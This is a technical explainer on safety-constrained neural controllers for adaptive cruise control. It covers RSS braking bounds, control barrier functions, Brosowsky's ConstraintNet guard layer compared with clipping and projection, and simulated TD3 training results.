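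The proper response can be expressed as a limit on the demanded acceleration that switches between two values. With Brosowsky's parameters and both cars at 30 m/s, the controller may accelerate at 3 m/s² when the gap is 30.1 m, and must brake at 7 m/s² when it is 29.9 m. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, acknowledges that such responses can be "quite harsh" on comfort and fuel use. An earlier remedy, in *Vision Zero* (2019), was to increase braking at a constant rate up to a maximum and then hold it, so the car must start braking sooner.

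### An upper bound that falls gradually

Brosowsky still requires an acceleration of −7 m/s² at or below the minimum distance and adds an upper bound, c_max, for larger gaps. The calculation again assumes that the lead vehicle starts braking fully now. The ego vehicle accelerates at 3 m/s² during the response time. Its acceleration then starts at c_max and falls at a constant 6 m/s³ (a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes) until the vehicle is braking at 7 m/s², which it holds until it stops. The correct c_max is the value at which the ego vehicle stops just short of the lead vehicle.

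To find it, write u for the speed at the end of the response time, j for the jerk limit and c for the unknown bound. The ego vehicle's stopping distance has three parts:

- Response: v·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ²
- Increasing braking, which lasts t = (b_ego + c)/j: u·t + ½·c·t² − ⅙·j·t³
- Full braking: w²/(2·b_ego), where w = u − (b_ego² − c²)/(2·j) is the speed at which full braking begins

The controller looks for the c at which the sum of these parts, minus the lead vehicle's stopping distance, equals the measured gap.

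With c = 0 and both cars at 30 m/s, the following car again travels 15.4 m during the response and reaches 31.5 m/s. The braking then builds up over 1.17 s, during which the car travels 35.2 m and slows to 27.4 m/s. It travels another 53.7 m under full braking before it stops. Subtracting the lead vehicle's 56.25 m from the total of 104.2 m leaves 48.0 m, so c_max is zero at a gap of 48 m.

For any gap above the minimum distance, there is exactly one solution. A higher c means a later and weaker slowdown, so the stopping distance always grows with c. At c = −7 m/s², the car brakes fully straight after the response time, as in plain RSS, and needs less room than the measured gap provides. As c increases, the stopping distance grows without limit, so it must use up the whole gap at exactly one value of c.

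Having only one solution matters in practice because the controller solves the equation, a fourth-degree polynomial in c, numerically and could pick the wrong solution if there were several. It also means that a simple search is enough. Halving the range from −7 to +3 m/s² 14 times locates c_max to within 0.001 m/s². Below 2.58 m/s the car may stop before it reaches full braking, so Brosowsky uses a second formula without the last phase. Brosowsky caps any solution above 3 m/s² at that value.

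The gradual part of the bound is for comfort. The proof that the vehicle avoids collisions requires only that it brake fully at or below the minimum distance and accelerate at no more than 3 m/s² at greater distances, so an engineer can change the jerk limit without redoing the proof.

### Worked example at 30 m/s

The table gives the results for two cars at 30 m/s, along with the lower bound of −3.5 m/s² that applies at this speed.

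| Gap | Time gap | c_max | Demands the network may make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 m or more | 2.3 s or more | +3 m/s² (cap) | −3.5 to +3 m/s² |
| 60 m | 2.0 s | +1.96 m/s² | −3.5 to +1.96 m/s² |
| 48 m | 1.6 s | 0 | −3.5 to 0 m/s² |
| 45 m | 1.5 s | −0.60 m/s² | −3.5 to −0.60 m/s² |
| 35 m | 1.17 s | −3.30 m/s² | −3.5 to −3.30 m/s² |
| 34.5 m | 1.15 s | −3.5 m/s² | −3.5 m/s² only |
| 30 m or less | 1.0 s or less | −7 m/s² | −7 m/s² only |

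To stay at a constant distance behind a car at constant speed, the controller has to be able to demand zero acceleration. At 30 m/s, it can't do this when the gap is below 48 m, so it slows down and the gap widens. The shortest gap it can hold steadily at that speed is therefore about 1.6 s. The limit is 1.5 s at 15 m/s and 1.65 s at 130 km/h.

Brosowsky's target of 2 s is well above this limit, but many of the time gaps that ISO allows are below it. At the shortest, 0.8 s, the cars would be 24 m apart and the limiter would require full braking. A carmaker using these parameters could not offer short time gaps on the motorway. The original minimum distance in UN Regulation No. 157 does not conflict with the limiter at 60 km/h. At that speed the minimum is 26.7 m, and the limiter allows steady following from 25.1 m.

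The lead vehicle's speed affects the calculation only through its stopping distance, so a different speed shifts every gap in the table by the same amount. A lead vehicle stops in 25 m from 20 m/s, compared with 56.25 m from 30 m/s, so the lower speed adds 31.25 m to each gap. The limiter then allows steady speed only at gaps of 79 m or more and requires full braking at 61 m or less. At a gap of 60 m, it allows gentle acceleration behind a car at 30 m/s but requires full braking behind one at 20 m/s.

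The calculation always assumes that the lead vehicle is about to brake at 8 m/s², whatever its current acceleration, so braking by the lead vehicle affects the bound only once its speed drops. The bound therefore doesn't require acceleration estimates, which are hard to obtain from noisy speed measurements. It also means that the controller keeps the same distance from a lead vehicle that is speeding up as from one that is slowing down, if their speeds are equal at that moment.

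The jerk limit has a large effect on how close the car can follow. According to *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), the standard for adaptive cruise control limits the average rate at which braking can increase to 2.5 m/s³ at speeds above 20 m/s and 5 m/s³ below 5 m/s. Brosowsky's limit of 6 m/s³ is higher than both. With a limit of 2.5 m/s³, following steadily at 30 m/s would require a gap of 72 m, or 2.4 s, so the controller could no longer hold its 2 s target. The higher value is defensible because it describes a hypothetical emergency stop, not everyday braking.

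The bound is continuous but very steep near the minimum distance. It falls from about −5.4 m/s² at 31 m to −7 m/s² at 30 m, with 0.5 m/s² of that drop in the last 10 cm. A small error in the measured distance therefore changes the command noticeably near 30 m but has little effect at 60 m.

### The lower bound and emergency braking

Brosowsky takes the lower bound from ISO 15622, the performance standard for adaptive cruise control. It depends on the ego vehicle's speed:

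- Below 5 m/s, c_min is −5 m/s².
- From 5 to 20 m/s, it rises evenly from −5 to −3.5 m/s². At 12.5 m/s, for example, it is −4.25 m/s².
- Above 20 m/s, it is −3.5 m/s².

The bound is stricter at high speed, where unexpected hard braking puts the traffic behind in more danger. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) gives the same range for the standard and adds that its limit on positive acceleration drops from 4 to 2 m/s² as speed increases. By that limit, Brosowsky's cap of 3 m/s² is too high for motorway speeds. Lowering the cap to 2 m/s² at those speeds would not weaken the collision guarantee, because the car would accelerate less than the calculation assumes.

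These limits come from the 2018 edition, which is still the published version, and they will need checking against the next one. ISO dated the new draft May 2026 and accepted public comments on it until 4 August. The 2018 edition also requires carmakers to state the system's braking capability clearly in the owner's manual, because ISO expects drivers to know its limits.

When c_max falls below c_min, Brosowsky gives priority to c_max. The limiter enters an emergency braking mode and sets c_min equal to c_max, which leaves only one possible command, so the network has no influence. With both cars at 30 m/s, this mode begins when the gap between them is about 34.5 m. The required braking then rises from 3.5 to 7 m/s² as the gap shrinks by another 4.5 m.

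The opposite priority would cause crashes. Suppose the gap is 30 m, the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle's braking is limited to 3.5 m/s². Even if the ego vehicle responds at once, it hits the lead vehicle after 3.7 s at a closing speed of 59 km/h. *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) describes a recorded traffic incident in which two cars slowed from about 55 mph to a stop in 10 s. The braking peaked at around 5 m/s², almost double the limit the researchers had found in commercial cruise control systems. They doubted that a system with that limit could have braked safely.

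Brosowsky's emergency mode acts whenever the gap is below the calculated distance, whether or not the lead vehicle is braking. A carmaker could instead leave these cases to the car's separate automatic emergency braking, but *Vision Zero* explains that manufacturers tune those systems to produce extremely few false alarms, so they miss more real dangers.

This can cause harsh braking when another car cuts in. If a car moves in 33 m ahead at the same speed of 30 m/s, c_max drops at once to −4.1 m/s². If it moves in 24 m ahead, c_max drops to −7 m/s², even though the two cars are not getting any closer. Many drivers would just ease off the accelerator, and under UN Regulation No. 157 the system should restore the distance without harsh braking. The full braking would be brief, because the minimum distance shrinks by 5 m for every 1 m/s that the ego vehicle loses. Slowing by 1.2 m/s is enough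 to bring the minimum distance down to 24 m, which takes about 0.4 s with the brake lag. The car then brakes less and less hard until the gap has opened up. Passengers would still feel a jolt, and removing it would require a separate rule for cut-ins and a new safety argument.

### Fitting the brake lag into the response time

In the calculation, the car keeps accelerating throughout the response time, then switches immediately to full braking. Real braking force builds up gradually, and the controller detects a small gap only at its next time step. Brosowsky assumes that the lower-level controller can deliver the demanded acceleration within the response time. Comparing speeds shows whether the simulated car satisfies this assumption.

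Take the worst case, in which the ego vehicle is accelerating at 3 m/s² when the gap reaches the minimum distance. RSS allows it to gain 1.5 m/s in the first 0.5 s and then requires it to lose 7 m/s every second. At any later time t, the assumed speed is

v + 1.5 − 7·(t − 0.5) = v + 5 − 7t

The simulated car may keep accelerating for one control step of 0.1 s, which adds 0.3 m/s. The controller then demands −7 m/s², and the actual acceleration moves from +3 towards −7 with a time constant of 0.3 s. Compared with an instant change of 10 m/s², this lag leaves the car at most 10 × 0.3 = 3 m/s too fast. Its speed is therefore never higher than

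v + 0.3 − 7·(t − 0.1) + 3 = v + 4 − 7t

During the response time, the simulated car is no faster than the calculation assumes, because it never accelerates harder than 3 m/s². After that, it is at least 1 m/s slower than assumed. It therefore never travels further than assumed, so the RSS minimum distance is large enough.

After 0.5 s the simulated car is braking at only 4.4 m/s², so its acceleration does not strictly meet the RSS rule. However, the car has already lost the speed it gained and is 0.3 m/s slower than at the start, whereas in the calculation it is 1.5 m/s faster.

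The comparison shows that, for this kind of lag, the control step plus the braking time constant must not exceed the response time. Here they add up to 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 s, which leaves 0.1 s for delays the simulator leaves out, such as the time needed to process radar data or for brake pressure to start rising. A car that needs 0.2 s for these delays would require a response time of 0.6 s, which would increase the minimum distance at 30 m/s from 30 m to about 35 m.

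For positive demands, the time constant is 0.7 s, which is longer than the response time. If c_max falls from 3 to 1 m/s², the car's acceleration may therefore stay above the new bound for a while. The guarantee still holds because the minimum distance allows for 3 m/s² until the braking demand arrives, and the shorter time constant applies from then on.

### Control barrier functions

Control theory offers a more general way to derive an acceleration limit. A control barrier function h measures the safety margin. It is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. The controller may use only commands for which

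dh/dt ≥ −κ·h

where κ is a positive constant. With a large margin, h may fall quickly. As the margin shrinks, h must fall ever more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A car that starts with a margin of zero or more therefore never loses it. A small κ makes the car brake early and gently, and a large one lets it brake late and hard.

Ames and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed this theory and applied it to adaptive cruise control. Their simplest margin is h = d − T·v, the amount by which the distance exceeds a time gap T of 1.8 s. The figure comes from a rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speedometer reading in km/h. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) uses the same margin with the condition above, which gives an upper bound on the acceleration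 in one line:

a ≤ [v_lead − v + κ·(d − T·v)] / T

When κ is 0.5 per second, both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the gap is 60 m, the bound on acceleration is 0.5 × 6 / 1.8 ≈ 1.7 m/s². If the gap is 54 m instead, the bound is zero. The bound can be calculated directly, without a numerical search.

However, this margin does not account for how hard the car can brake. If the lead vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and the gap is 54 m, h is zero and the state still counts as safe, but the formula requires braking at 11.1 m/s², which is impossible for a car that can only brake at 7 m/s². A function is a control barrier function only if, in every safe state, at least one available command satisfies the condition, so the simple time gap does not qualify once braking is limited.

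Ames and colleagues simulated a car at 18 m/s approaching another at 10 m/s from 150 m away. The controller kept the time gap but exceeded the comfort limits on acceleration and braking. They then replaced the margin with one that includes the distance needed to slow down when braking is limited to a quarter of gravitational acceleration, about 2.5 m/s². With the new margin, the car braked earlier, kept the time gap and stayed within the limit. A simplified version of this margin also worked, but kept the car further back than necessary.

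*Optimal Control Barrier Functions* (2024) likewise builds the margin from the stopping distance, and recommends assuming a worst-case deceleration of the lead vehicle where safety is critical. Using Brosowsky's braking values and, for simplicity, no response time, the margin is

h = d − v²/(2 × 7) + v_lead²/(2 × 8)

If the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², its speed cancels out of the condition, which becomes

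a ≤ 7·(κ·h/v − 1)

When the margin is used up, the bound requires exactly −7 m/s², which the car can deliver. With κ = 0.75 per second and both cars at 30 m/s, the bound reaches zero at 48 m, the same gap as in Brosowsky's calculation. But at 30 m it requires only −3.2 m/s² instead of −7, because the margin does not account for a delayed response. A controller for a real car would have to account for that delay.

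Brake lag complicates this approach because the condition limits the actual acceleration, but the controller sets only the demanded acceleration, which affects h one step later through the lag. Ames and colleagues give a construction for such indirect effects when commands are unlimited, but in 2016 they called the limited case an open question. RSS avoids the problem by counting the lag as part of the response time.

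Tuning is another difficulty. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) showed, in simulations of a car behind a braking leader, that parameters such as κ can strongly affect whether any permitted command exists. Adjusting them while driving helped. Brosowsky's calculation remains feasible without such tuning because it never requires more than 7 m/s² of braking, provided the tyres and road surface can deliver that much.

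## Building the limit into the neural network

Once the software has calculated c_min and c_max, it has to keep the network's command between them. The simplest method is clipping, which replaces a command outside the safe interval with the nearest bound. In 2020, Brosowsky and colleagues at Porsche and the FZI research centre proposed an alternative called ConstraintNet. Its last layer, the guard layer, can only produce commands inside the interval.

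### How ConstraintNet works

ConstraintNet calculates the demanded acceleration in four steps:

1. The network takes in the two bounds, suitably rescaled, along with the usual measurements.
2. The layers with learned weights calculate two numbers, z₁ and z₂, which can take any value.
3. The softmax function turns them into two positive averaging weights that add up to one: p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂) and p₂ = e^z₂ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂).
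4. The output is the weighted average of the bounds: demand = p₁·c_min + p₂·c_max.

The last two steps form the guard layer and contain nothing learned. (Equation 4.49 in Brosowsky's thesis prints c_min in both places. The second should be c_max, because otherwise the output would always equal c_min.)

The proof that the demand stays in the interval takes two lines:

demand = p₁·c_min + p₂·c_max = c_min + p₂·(c_max − c_min)

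Since 0 < p₂ < 1 and c_max ≥ c_min, it follows that c_min ≤ demand ≤ c_max.

The learned weights influence only p₂, so the result holds whatever their values, even for a network that has had no training at all.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 60 m apart, so the bounds are −3.5 and +1.96 m/s². If the network outputs (0, 0), both averaging weights are 0.5 and the demand is the midpoint, −0.77 m/s². If it outputs (−1, 1), p₂ is 0.881 and the demand is about +1.31 m/s². Only the difference between the two outputs matters, so (4, 6) gives the same demand as (−1, 1).

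The demand never reaches either bound, because an exponential is always positive and p₂ therefore can't be exactly 0 or 1. But outputs of (−5, 5), for example, give a demand only 0.00025 m/s² below c_max.

This does not interfere with emergency braking, because both bounds are then −7 and their weighted average is −7 whatever the weights.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic. With 32-bit numbers, rounding can move the result past a bound by about a millionth of a m/s², which is harmless. A corrupted weight that makes z₁ or z₂ overflow to infinity is more serious, because the softmax function then returns no valid number. The car's software has to catch that separately.

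### Why the network needs to know the bounds

The same pair of network outputs gives different demands when the bounds change. The outputs (−1, 1) give a demand of +1.31 m/s² at a gap of 60 m, but −0.95 m/s² at 45 m, where c_max is −0.60 m/s². To demand −1 m/s² at both gaps, the network has to change the difference z₂ − z₁ from −0.17 at 60 m to 1.83 at 45 m. It could in principle learn to compute the bounds from the distance and speeds, but supplying them makes this unnecessary.

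With clipping, a network that outputs −1 m/s² produces a command of −1 m/s² at both gaps, because clipping does not change permitted commands. In this respect, the guard layer makes the learning task harder than clipping does. With the guard layer, an error in c_max can also shift the command even when it is far from either bound, unless the learned layers compensate.

Brosowsky sees the same property as an advantage, because the network can't learn its task without using the bounds. In an informal test, Brosowsky took networks trained to find the eyes and nose of a single face and gave them two portraits joined into one picture, along with a box around the left-hand face. ConstraintNet found the features correctly, but a network with a clipping-type layer placed them too far towards the other face, even though it had received the same box as an input. The test used only one picture, but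 the result fits Brosowsky's argument, since a network with a clipping layer can do well on most examples while ignoring the box.

### What each method passes back in training

Engineers can clip the command after it leaves the network, in which case the training algorithm treats clipping as part of the car and the road, or they can make clipping the network's last layer, so that training takes its effect into account. Both versions, like the guard layer, keep every command in the interval during and after training, so the choice affects only how well the network learns.

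In TD3, the gradient that trains the actor depends on how the critic's estimate changes with the command and how the command changes with the network's output. If either rate of change is zero, the gradient is zero.

Suppose the bounds are again −3.5 and +1.96 m/s², and the network outputs +3 m/s² when −1 would be best. A clipping layer reduces the output to +1.96. The critic may correctly estimate that less acceleration would be better, but lowering the network's output from 3 to 2.9 still gives +1.96. The gradient is therefore zero, and training on this state doesn't correct the output. The output can still improve if training on other states changes the shared weights in the right direction.

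When the command is clipped after the network, the critic scores the unclipped command. Commands of 3 and 2.9 are clipped to the same value and lead to the same motion and reward, so a perfectly accurate critic would rate them equally, and the gradient would again be zero. A real critic is an approximation and usually has a nonzero gradient there, but it may point the wrong way.

The guard layer has no outside region. Its output changes with z₂ at the rate

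p₁·p₂·(c_max − c_min)

This rate is 1.37 at the midpoint of the example interval and 0.57 for outputs of (−1, 1). Brosowsky argues that such smooth gradients suit training better than a layer that passes back no gradient outside the interval. However, the gradients become very small near the bounds. For outputs of (−5, 5) the rate is 0.00025, so training is very slow to correct a network that has drifted that far.

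| Method | Command well inside the interval | Command beyond a bound |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping after the network | Full slope of the critic's estimate | Zero if the critic is accurate, otherwise unreliable |
| Clipping as a layer | Full slope of the critic's estimate | Zero |
| Guard layer | Slope multiplied by p₁·p₂·(c_max − c_min) | Cannot occur, but the gradient fades near the bounds |

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analysed the two kinds of clipping in their general form, projection, which moves a forbidden action to the nearest permitted one. They proved that the best achievable performance is the same for both. The individual training updates are also identical for some algorithms that choose actions at random from a learned distribution, but they differ for algorithms with a deterministic policy, such as TD3.

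They illustrated the difference with a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, by adjusting its action in one fixed state 50 times. Without a limit, the action reached the optimum, which happened to be safe. With projection after the policy, the action settled at an unsafe value, and correcting it did not give the best available action. With a projection layer, the action could improve along the edge of the permitted region but not move into it. A following controller has only one output, so there is no edge to move along and the entire gradient disappears.

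A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the square of the correction. In the example above, with a penalty factor of 1, correcting 3 to 1.96 m/s² would reduce the reward by 1.04², or about 1.08. The critic's estimate then has a slope outside the interval, which training can use to move the policy's output back toward it. The penalty also changes the objective. Because the critic's estimate includes future penalties, a following controller might keep a longer gap than the original reward favours, to avoid later corrections.

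The reward penalty doesn't help a projection layer, because the signal still has to pass through the layer's zero gradient. Earlier researchers instead penalised the correction directly when updating the policy, but in one of Markgraf and colleagues' illustrations this brought the action back only as far as the edge. They propose training a second critic to estimate future penalties. In their experiments, the lost gradients harmed projection layers more than projection after the policy. With suitable remedies, the layers matched or beat projection after the policy in a range of tasks. The study supports Brosowsky's criticism of the clipping layer, but it does not test a guard layer, so it doesn't support the claim that the guard layer is better.

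### Limits on several outputs

A controller that also steers has at least two outputs, and their limits may depend on each other. Braking and cornering, for example, share the tyres' grip. If the tyres can deliver at most 7 m/s² in any direction, separate limits of 7 m/s² on braking and cornering would still permit both at once, a combined acceleration of 9.9 m/s².

The guard layer can handle such cases if the permitted region is a convex polytope, which means that it has flat sides and no dents. In two dimensions this is a polygon such as a triangle. The network produces one number for each corner, softmax turns these numbers into positive averaging weights, and the output is the weighted average of the corners:

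output = p₁·v₁ + p₂·v₂ + … + p_M·v_M

where v₁ to v_M are the M corners. An average of this kind always lies inside the polytope, and an interval is simply the case with two corners.

For the tyres, engineers could use a kite with corners at full braking (−7, 0), full acceleration (3, 0) and full cornering to either side (0, 7) and (0, −7). The first number in each pair is the forward acceleration and the second is the sideways acceleration. Averaging the corners with equal weights gives (−1, 0), which is gentle braking in a straight line. The kite excludes full braking combined with full cornering. It covers only about 60% of the combinations the tyres can safely handle, but extra corners would cover more.

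Each additional corner requires more parameters and computation. If the last hidden layer has 256 units, each corner adds one network output with 257 learned parameters, and the guard layer has to multiply that corner's coordinates by its averaging weight. This is negligible for a few corners, but a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. A planner that outputs 30 accelerations, one for each 0.1 s of the next 3 s, would need more than a billion corners.

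When each output has its own independent interval, Brosowsky avoids this by giving each output a separate guard layer with two corners, so the planner needs only 60 numbers. A limit on how quickly acceleration may change from one step to the next would link the outputs, and fixed separate intervals would no longer be enough. Engineers would then need a layer tailored to the problem or a method that doesn't use corners.

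Brosowsky derives tailored layers for a sector of a circle and for a region with no upper limit. Brosowsky's thesis also suggests splitting a region with dents into triangles, making a prediction in each, and using the prediction from the triangle most likely to contain the right answer.

### Running time

Brosowsky measured how the limits affect performance on a different task, finding facial features in photographs. The data set, CelebA, contains about 200,000 pictures of faces, of which 19,961 form the test set. All networks were versions of ResNet50, a standard network for images. The predicted positions of the nose and both eyes had to be inside a given box in one experiment, and that of the nose inside a given triangle in another. The projection layer used a general-purpose solver to find the nearest permitted point for each picture.

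| Task | Measure | No limit | Guard layer | Projection layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features in a box | Running the test set | 33 s | 33 s | 65 s |
| Three features in a box | Total training | 53 h 51 min | 15 h 55 min | 20 h 17 min |
| Nose in a triangle | Running the test set | 33 s | 34 s | 296 s |
| Nose in a triangle | Total training | 20 h 19 min | 12 h 52 min | 55 h 29 min |

The guard layer added almost nothing to the running time, whereas projection doubled it for boxes and multiplied it by nine for triangles. Projection needed fewer passes through the training data, but each pass took so much longer that training took longer overall.

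The guard layer was also slightly more accurate. With boxes as the limits, its squared error was 11.2 against 12.0, and with triangles it was 3.0 against 3.3. The networks without limits did worse, at 17.4 and 8.0, but that comparison is uneven because Brosowsky drew the boxes and triangles around the true positions of the features, which gave the networks with limits a strong hint.

These times are of little use for judging a following controller, because projecting onto an interval or a box is just clipping, which takes two comparisons per output and needs no solver. Computing time alone is therefore no reason to prefer the guard layer for a single demanded acceleration. The triangle result is more relevant to controllers with linked outputs, although Brosowsky ran the pictures in batches of 64 on a desktop graphics card, whereas a car's control unit has to handle one situation at a time.

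### Newer ways to build in limits

Engineers usually write limits as inequalities, and finding the corners they define can be slow when there are many outputs. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, avoid this step with a layer that works directly from the inequalities. It calculates how far the network's output u violates each one and applies a correction that removes exactly those violations. For a single acceleration, the formula becomes

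demand = u + max(0, c_min − u) − max(0, u − c_max)

For a single output, HardNet's formula is the same as clipping, so its gradient is also zero outside the interval. The formula is useful when there are several outputs, because it replaces an iterative solver. Min and Azizan also proved that a large enough network with this layer can still approximate, as closely as desired, any continuous function that obeys the limits. They describe HardNet as the first method with an efficient forward pass for more than one inequality that varies with the input, but ConstraintNet had already achieved this in 2020 for regions whose corners are known.

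In one test, Min and Azizan simulated a vehicle that had to avoid two elliptical obstacles while keeping a cost function low. The control barrier functions described earlier supplied the limits. The network with HardNet never violated them and had an average cost of 519. A network trained with penalties instead had a lower cost, 480, but violated them. A conventional filter that corrected a hand-designed controller at every step also obeyed the limits, but its cost was 948 and it took 579 ms to run, against 2.7 ms for HardNet. Part of the difference in cost between the filter and HardNet comes from training, because the hand-designed controller ignored the obstacles and the filter could only make the smallest correction that satisfied the limits at each moment.

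HardNet can't impose more limits than there are outputs, counting an upper and lower bound on the same quantity as one. The kite has four sides facing in different directions, and the network has only two outputs, so HardNet can't enforce it. *CAffNet* (2026) removes this restriction by splitting the limits into smaller groups, and still uses an explicit formula. *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (2025) combines one network that performs the task with another that keeps the output within the limits, and proves that the pair can approximate any continuous function that obeys those limits. *Pinet* (2025) uses true projection, finding the nearest permitted point by repeated approximation, whereas HardNet's formula generally doesn't give the nearest point. Pinet's layer can be added to any network.

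Other methods handle limits with curved boundaries. In the tyre example, the real limit is a circle, because the combined acceleration must not exceed 7 m/s². *SOC-Net* (2026) enforces limits of this type, called second-order cone constraints, so engineers would not have to approximate the circle with a polygon. Earlier methods for the general case needed a solver, an iterative procedure or a known interior point for each input. *HardNet++* (2026) handles more general nonlinear limits for which no formula gives the nearest permitted point.

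*ShardNet* (2026) allows the permitted region to have several separate pieces. This matters when a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but not go through the middle, because averaging the two options would cause a crash. A second network selects a piece, and a projection layer keeps the output inside it. At least one piece must be non-empty for every input, just as a following controller needs at least one permitted acceleration in every state.

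All these layers assume that someone has already worked out the limits. For complex robots, finding the limits can be harder than enforcing them, and some recent work in reinforcement learning trains a network to estimate which actions are safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses such an estimate to correct unsafe actions with an explicit formula. One version predicts the next state with a model of the robot, and errors in the model can push the correction in the wrong direction. Another learns the safety of each action directly, which makes the correction faster and less sensitive to those errors.

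*FAITH* (2026) also replaces the correction with a learned network, because calculating it exactly can take too long for a robot with many joints. The safety condition then holds only to within the network's learning error. A following controller does not need a learned correction, because its limits come from a formula and enforcing them on one number takes almost no time.

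## What happened when limited and unlimited controllers were trained

Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cruise Control*, trained four versions of a following controller and compared how they drove in simulation: a network with no limit, one with clipping after the network, one with clipping as its last layer (the projection layer), and one with the guard layer. All four received the bounds of the safe interval, c_min and c_max, as inputs, so even the unlimited network had the information it needed to stay inside the interval. Brosowsky's thesis contains the full results.

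### The simulated traffic

Each simulated drive lasts up to five minutes and starts with random speeds and a random distance between the two vehicles. The lead vehicle holds its speed, varies it, or moves in stop-and-go traffic. The simulator generates these movements at random rather than from recordings of real traffic. Every two minutes on average, a different lead vehicle appears at a new distance and speed, with a 1 in 1,200 chance in each 0.1 s step. This simulates another car cutting in or the old one leaving the lane. If the distance reaches zero, the drive counts as a crash and ends.

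### The reward

The reward has two parts. Brosowsky took the first from a 2011 design by Desjardins and Chaib-draa, which scores the time gap and whether it is growing or shrinking. The score is highest for gaps between 1.9 and 2.1 s, or 57 to 63 m at 30 m/s. A car with the wrong gap scores better if it is correcting the error.

The second part subtracts a cost for discomfort at every step:

cost = 6·|demanded acceleration| + 14·|change in actual acceleration| / 0.1 s

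Over a whole manoeuvre, the first term gives a penalty of about 60 points for every m/s of speed gained or lost, however gently the car accelerates or brakes. The second adds 140 points for every m/s² by which the acceleration changes. The total penalty for stopping from 20 m/s is therefore about 1,200 + 560 = 1,760 points at a steady 2 m/s² and 1,200 + 1,960 = 3,160 points at 7 m/s². Hard braking receives nearly twice the penalty, even when it is the only way to avoid a crash.

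### Training with TD3

TD3 stands for "twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient". The algorithm adds a little random noise to each command to try alternatives. It stores every step (the state, the command, the reward and the next state) and trains on random batches of 256 stored steps, so it can learn from each one many times. For the first 10,000 steps, about 17 minutes of driving, the commands are entirely random.

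The critic learns to estimate the value of a command as the immediate reward plus 0.99 times the value of what follows. A reward 10 s ahead therefore counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Training tends to push the actor toward commands that the critic overrates, and TD3 reduces this problem in three ways. It trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, hence "twin" in its name. It updates the actor only every second step, so the critics' estimates can improve between updates, hence "delayed". It also adds noise to the commands used to train the critics, so the actor is less likely to learn commands that score well only because of a narrow spike in the estimates.

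Brosowsky trained each network for a million steps, or about 28 hours of simulated driving. In the limited versions, the safe interval applied throughout, including to the exploratory commands. Each version consisted of six networks that started from different random weights. Each network then made 100 test drives, for a total of up to 50 hours per version.

### Crashes, accuracy and comfort

The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the six networks.

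| Version | Drives with a crash | Mean time-gap error | Mean absolute acceleration | Mean absolute jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 7 ± 11% | 1.29 ± 0.49 s | 0.32 m/s² | 0.07 m/s³ |
| Clipping after the network | 0 | 0.52 ± 0.20 s | 0.35 m/s² | 0.09 m/s³ |
| Projection layer | 0 | 0.82 ± 0.49 s | 0.33 m/s² | 0.08 m/s³ |
| Guard layer | 0 | 0.52 ± 0.16 s | 0.35 m/s² | 0.08 m/s³ |

The unlimited networks crashed about once every 70 minutes and followed less accurately than the limited ones. One likely reason the limited networks followed better is that their cars never crash in training, so every drive runs its full length and gives the network more ordinary following to learn from.

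An error of 0.52 s is about 16 m at 30 m/s. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the average includes the time a car needs to correct its distance after a new lead vehicle appears.

Comfort was similar in all four versions. The unlimited networks had the lowest average acceleration, but a car that corrects its distance less also accelerates and brakes less. These averages don't measure how often the limiter forced emergency braking, which a passenger would notice far more than a small change in average acceleration.

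### What six networks can show

A few bad networks probably account for most of the crashes behind the 7 ± 11% crash rate, since rates can't fall below zero and so can't be spread evenly around 7% that widely. For example, five networks that crash in 2% of drives and one that crashes in 32% would give these figures. Two engineers who each trained one unlimited network could reach opposite conclusions about whether unlimited networks are safe.

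The spread also makes some differences in time-gap error hard to interpret. The guard layer's mean error is 0.77 s lower than that of the unlimited networks, about 3.7 times the standard error of that difference, so luck with the starting weights is an unlikely explanation. It is only 0.30 s lower than the projection layer's, 1.4 times the standard error, and luck could easily explain that. The guard layer and clipping after the network have the same mean error. The results support using a limit but don't establish which way of enforcing it is best.

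Brosowsky's case for the guard layer therefore depends more on the training curves. Training was fastest and steadiest with the guard layer, followed by the projection layer, clipping after the network, and no limit. Brosowsky attributes this to the guard layer's smooth gradients, but that does not explain why training was faster with the projection layer, which passes back no gradient outside the interval, than with clipping after the network. The projection layer's larger final error fits better with the finding by Markgraf and colleagues that lost gradients harm projection layers more.

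The settings matter at least as much as the method, but Brosowsky varied them only for the guard layer. The guard layer's error was 0.52 s at the standard exploration noise of 0.35 m/s². It rose to 0.86 s with less noise, and to 1.15 and 1.07 s at two higher noise levels. All three of these errors are larger than the projection layer's error at the standard setting. The other versions might also have done better with settings chosen for them.

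Network size had a large effect too. With 64 units per layer instead of 256, the guard layer's error was 2.16 ± 1.09 s, probably because the network was too small for the task. With 512 units, the error fell to 0.44 s and the spread across the six networks fell to 0.06 s.

### The price of comfort

Brosowsky also trained the guard layer with different comfort weights. These are some of the results:

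| Weight on demanded acceleration | Weight on jerk | Mean time-gap error | Mean absolute acceleration | Mean absolute jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.26 s | 0.44 m/s² | 0.73 m/s³ |
| 0 | 14 | 0.34 s | 0.39 m/s² | 0.10 m/s³ |
| 6 | 0 | 0.48 s | 0.36 m/s² | 0.19 m/s³ |
| 6 | 14 | 0.52 s | 0.35 m/s² | 0.08 m/s³ |
| 12.5 | 14 | 2.17 s | 0.27 m/s² | 0.06 m/s³ |

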